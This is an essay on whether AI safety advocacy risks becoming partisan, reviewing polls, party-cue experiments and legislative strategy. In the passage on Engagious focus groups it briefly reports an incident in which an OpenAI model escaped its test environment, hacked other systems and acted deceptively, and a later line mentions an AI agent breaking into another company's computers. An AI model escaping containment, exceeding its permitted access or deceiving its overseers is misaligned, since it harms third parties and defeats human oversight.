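Some evidence suggests that politicians already divide opinion on AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that polls Americans daily, found that Republicans' average support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Its author suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much power their party has. Republicans may have been following Trump, or they may have felt safer with AI once their party was in charge.

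Opinion on data centres moved the other way. Between the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Republicans were turning against data centres even though their president's administration promoted them. However, people can judge a data centre by its noise and its effect on their electricity bills. Hardly anyone can judge from experience whether humans might lose control of AI, so party cues should matter more on that question.

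Experiments may exaggerate how much cues matter in daily life. When Skytte (2025) used real news coverage instead of statements written by researchers in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, most people barely changed their views on policy. This is a serious objection to the second premise, although small effects could add up if people heard the same cues for years. The partisan gap on climate took more than a decade to become wide.

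### Do politicians from the other party repel voters?

The closest thing to a direct test on AI is the polling company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which asked 1,690 adults about a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. A random half read that Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Verasight reported the results for Republicans in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

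| View of the stock-transfer bill | Proposed by "a Senator" | Proposed by Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, in favour | 69% | 64% |
| All adults, strongly in favour | 21% | 24% |
| All adults, strongly opposed | 12% | 15% |
| Republicans, in favour | 59% | 48% |

If about 600 respondents were Republicans, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 9 points between the two Republican groups. The 11-point fall is therefore probably real, but its true size is very uncertain. That fall would also account for about 4 points of the 5-point drop in overall support, so Sanders's name seems to have made little difference to everyone else. Nicholson found the same pattern with Obama and McCain, whose names lowered support in the other party without raising it in their own.

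The experiment doesn't show how Republicans would react if Sanders warned them about AI risk. Taking half of a company's stock is the kind of proposal that people expect from a democratic socialist, so Republicans may have used his name to judge what the bill would do as well as who sponsored it. Nearly half of them still supported it. Verasight also didn't test a Republican sponsor.

Ma and Miles (2025) tested party cues on a hypothetical trade agreement. People supported the agreement less if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it, so either cue could start a division. But Afrouzi and colleagues found no backlash when people heard a president's actual arguments. A Democratic senator who explains the danger at length may do less harm among Republicans than a headline that gives only the senator's name and position.

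### Tests of AI messages and speakers

Several other studies of AI messages mostly measure something other than the effect of the messenger. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to groups that read about AI's benefits or harms to the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text added 21 points to belief that AI would help the environment, and the negative text lowered it by 29. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference, but neither represented a party, and readers would expect either to report such findings.

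Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked voters whether they agreed with statements by well-known people. They work with the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. Of the voters surveyed, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment", which was the hardest statement to disagree with. 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Voters did not see who had made each statement, so the results don't show whether they would listen to a pope or a Republican senator.

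*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women. In July, participants heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and the account persuaded both liberals and conservatives. Because the speakers and the content changed together, conservatives may have distrusted the executives or may have found an event more convincing than a prediction. Focus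 groups are also too small to represent all voters.

Participants in the July groups also supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a result that may be more useful to advocates. Conservatives preferred specific measures, such as a way to switch off a dangerous system, over "more regulation" in general.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from a series of short lists. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The rankings are relative, so people who ranked extinction last did not necessarily reject the warning. The messages had no named speakers, so the study did not test whether a speaker's party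 affects the response.

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe an experiment that randomly varied both message and source. It covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not loss of control. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that randomly attributes the same warning about catastrophic AI risk to politicians from different parties. Such an experiment would need at least seven groups:

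1. No warning
2. The warning without a named speaker
3. The same warning from a Democratic senator
4. The same warning from a Republican senator
5. The same warning from both senators
6. The Democrat's warning, followed by a Republican leader's rejection
7. The Republican's warning, followed by a Democratic leader's rejection

Among Republicans, the difference between groups 2 and 3 would show whether a Democratic speaker repels them, and the difference between groups 3 and 6 would show how much their own leader's reply adds. The other groups would allow the same comparisons among Democrats. Researchers should ask participants about their worry and their support for a particular rule, then repeat the questions a month later.

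The experiment would need about 1,570 people from each party in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference when support is near 50%. With seven groups and two parties, the total is about 22,000. That would be expensive but possible, since the climate megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues had more than 31,000 participants.

### Would the recruits dominate the news?

Gore appeared in about half of Fox News's climate stories in 2006 and 2007, and few other politicians competed with him for attention. A Democrat who takes up AI risk has to share news coverage with Trump, Hawley, Steve Bannon and the heads of the AI companies, so the fourth premise is weaker for AI than it was for climate.

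Opponents can still choose which advocates to feature, as Fox's producers did, and they can also present public worry about AI as a Democratic campaign. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls an AI survey by Blue Rose Research a "Democratic Party messaging document". It cites the survey's last slide, which shows that the purpose was to find out which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". The figures could still be accurate, but the slide gave ITIF an easy reason to dismiss them.

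### Would the other party's leaders object?

Some Republican leaders, including Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, have already resisted strong AI rules for reasons that have little to do with which Democrats support them, such as competition with China. The choice of messengers may therefore not explain their opposition. But if Frances Lee's account of party rivalry is right, Republicans with no strong view on a bill could turn against it if its sponsors are mostly Democrats.

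*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) lists reliance on advocates associated with one party among the possible causes of division. The study draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Early laws attracted support from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as AI became linked to subjects the parties already fought over, companies coordinated their lobbying and legislators considered stronger rules. But only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied to the survey, and the study did not cover bills that failed.

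If Republican leaders opposed AI safety measures, some of their voters might not follow. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and donors had influenced its position. Safety advocates could therefore publicize the AI industry's campaign spending, though their opponents could point to Anthropic's $40 million for the safety side.

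### The case for partisan messengers

On 30 November 2026, a writer called garrison disputed the warning in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety advocates discuss strategy. Garrison argues that a popular position makes the politician who adopts it look better, and that the position looks no worse. The argument applies only to issues that are as prominent and popular as regulating AI companies has become. A campaign that avoids partisan figures will also reach fewer people, because many of the largest audiences belong to them. Garrison also supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

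The Institute for Family Studies' survey *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more likely to support candidates who would protect children from harm by AI and less likely to support candidates who would override state AI laws. This suggests a Republican could gain from supporting some kinds of AI regulation, but it doesn't show how those voters would react if Democrats led the campaign.

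Garrison's main examples are Trump's retreats on tariffs and on the federal immigration operation in Minneapolis, both of which came during intense partisan criticism. They show that a leader yielded, but to show that the criticism didn't deepen the partisan divide, we would need polls in which Republicans' views of these policies stayed the same or moved toward the Democrats' position. Garrison offers none. Trump may have retreated because independents or investors objected while most Republicans still agreed with him. In that case, partisan criticism would have changed the policy but left the public divided.

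That might satisfy an advocate who cares only about what Trump does. But in both examples Trump stopped something he had started, whereas regulating AI would require him to start something and keep it going. Retreating on tariffs also pleased the stock market. Garrison acknowledges that Trump would probably expect a slowdown in AI to hurt the market, which would make him much harder to persuade.

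The third example also concerns a leader, President Biden, who did not loosen his border policy when Republicans attacked it. Only the fourth involves ordinary people's reactions. When Sanders criticized Flock cameras, which record vehicles' number plates, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. They may have opposed the cameras already, and people who changed their minds because of Sanders would have had little reason to post. Verasight's experiment is better evidence because it randomized who saw his name, and it points the other way.

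### Would the division cost more than it gained?

A campaign might accept some division if it needed attention badly enough. The example below uses invented probabilities to compare a quiet campaign with one that relies on well-known Democrats.

| Invented example | Quiet campaign | Mainly Democratic advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Congress takes up a bill | 10% | 40% |
| The bill passes if Congress takes it up | 50% | 15% |
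| Overall chance of a law | 5% | 6% |
| The law survives a change of government | 90% | 50% |
| Overall chance of a lasting law | 4.5% | 3% |

Here the Democratic advocates slightly improve the chance of a law but reduce the chance of a lasting one. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years may care more about passing a law quickly than about making it last. But until January 2029, a federal law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, so people who want a law soon especially need Republican support. Support from Democrats alone is more useful in states they control.

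Political attention may also fail to produce active supporters. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, in which all but a control group saw fictional political statements about AI and jobs. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to act by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic or balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. An advocate's warning could therefore win support for a policy, while an opponent's reassuring reply made people less willing to campaign for it.

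The statements also brought opinions closer together, because people who were hopeful about AI reacted more to the negative statement and people who were worried reacted more to the positive one. This is evidence against the idea that political debate about AI must divide people. But none of the statements came from a real politician, so participants had no party leader to follow or reject.

### If the recruits were Republicans

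Relying on Republicans could repel Democrats for the same reasons. Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020 lowered Democrats' intentions to get vaccinated. In the climate experiment by Van Boven and colleagues, Democrats supported a policy less when Republicans proposed it, but still favoured it on average. Democrats who already want more AI regulation might accept it from Republicans with less enthusiasm, as Democrats in Congress did with the First Step Act.

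A Republican campaign might also produce a different policy. Conservatives in the groups run by Engagious worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips, and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI technology. If advocates built their case around beating China, Democrats who prefer international cooperation could object to the policy itself. Democratic leaders would also have reason to deny Trump a success.

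The drawbacks of relying on either party are therefore similar in kind but probably differ in size. While Trump is president, Republican advocates can offer influence over the person who would sign or veto a bill, which Democrats cannot. Conservatives with secure standing could also vouch for the cause, as they did for prison reform. The Republicans' advantage would shrink if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028.

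### Advice from other writers

Some writers on AI safety advise advocates to avoid unrelated causes. One of them imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, so people start to wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid. Advocates who follow this advice have to stay quiet about other things they care about, and may lose allies who expect support in return. The advice is also hard to apply to politicians, since every senator has positions on abortion, taxes and immigration, and recruiting one brings those positions into the campaign.

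Others, including Heninger, recommend recruiting advocates from both parties. This takes longer, and the advocates may have to defend working with the other party, as Gingrich did after his advertisement with Pelosi. It may also weaken the policy, as it did with the First Step Act.

A third group thinks AI will become partisan once enough voters care about it, no matter who raises the issue. They want to keep public attention low and pass bills that few people notice, an approach sometimes called "Secret Congress". State health boards required the hepatitis B vaccine in much the same way. But quiet negotiations favour people with access to legislators, including industry lobbyists. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that without public pressure, American policy will probably favour AI companies. The events of September 2026 have also made it much harder to keep AI out of the news.

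Jacobson and colleagues describe a related method in state legislatures, which they call "subsystem shopping": supporters of a bill place it in a policy area where the parties fight less. This can work for a rule about one use of AI, such as setting insurance prices, but a law covering the most powerful models is too broad to fit easily into one such area.

### How AI differs from climate change

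Climate action had some Republican advocates, but Republicans have begun criticizing AI before the parties have settled on opposing positions. A Republican voter can worry about AI and still agree with Hawley or Bannon. Those critics may not provide votes for a particular bill, but they make it harder to present concern about AI as a purely Democratic cause.

The AI industry is also less united than the oil industry. Oil companies funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science for years, whereas several AI companies have asked for slower development while others in the industry fund campaigns against regulation. An executive who asks for limits on his own company is in principle an unexpected messenger, but many people suspect a selfish motive. Verasight found that only 9% of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought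 they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Executives may be more useful for dividing the industry's lobbying than for persuading conservative voters.

People can also trace some AI incidents to a particular company's system. Climate scientists usually have to explain how warming made a storm or drought more likely, which gives opponents more room to argue. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is easier to understand, although opponents can still call it an ordinary security failure.

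The largest difference may be the president. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the partisan split over AI companies' reputations, visible by May 2026, emerged under an administration that promotes AI. Republican support for developing AI had overtaken Democratic support before then. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban and the warnings of September 2026 came too late to have caused either change. Trump could therefore widen the partisan gap no matter who speaks for AI safety, especially as more Republicans learn his views on AI.

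Trump could also narrow the partisan divide on AI risk by endorsing mandatory safety tests, which would send Republicans a strong signal from their own party in favour of a policy that most Democrats already support. Jared Kushner helped change Trump's mind about prison reform, and a Republican Trump trusts is more likely than a Democratic senator to change his mind about AI.
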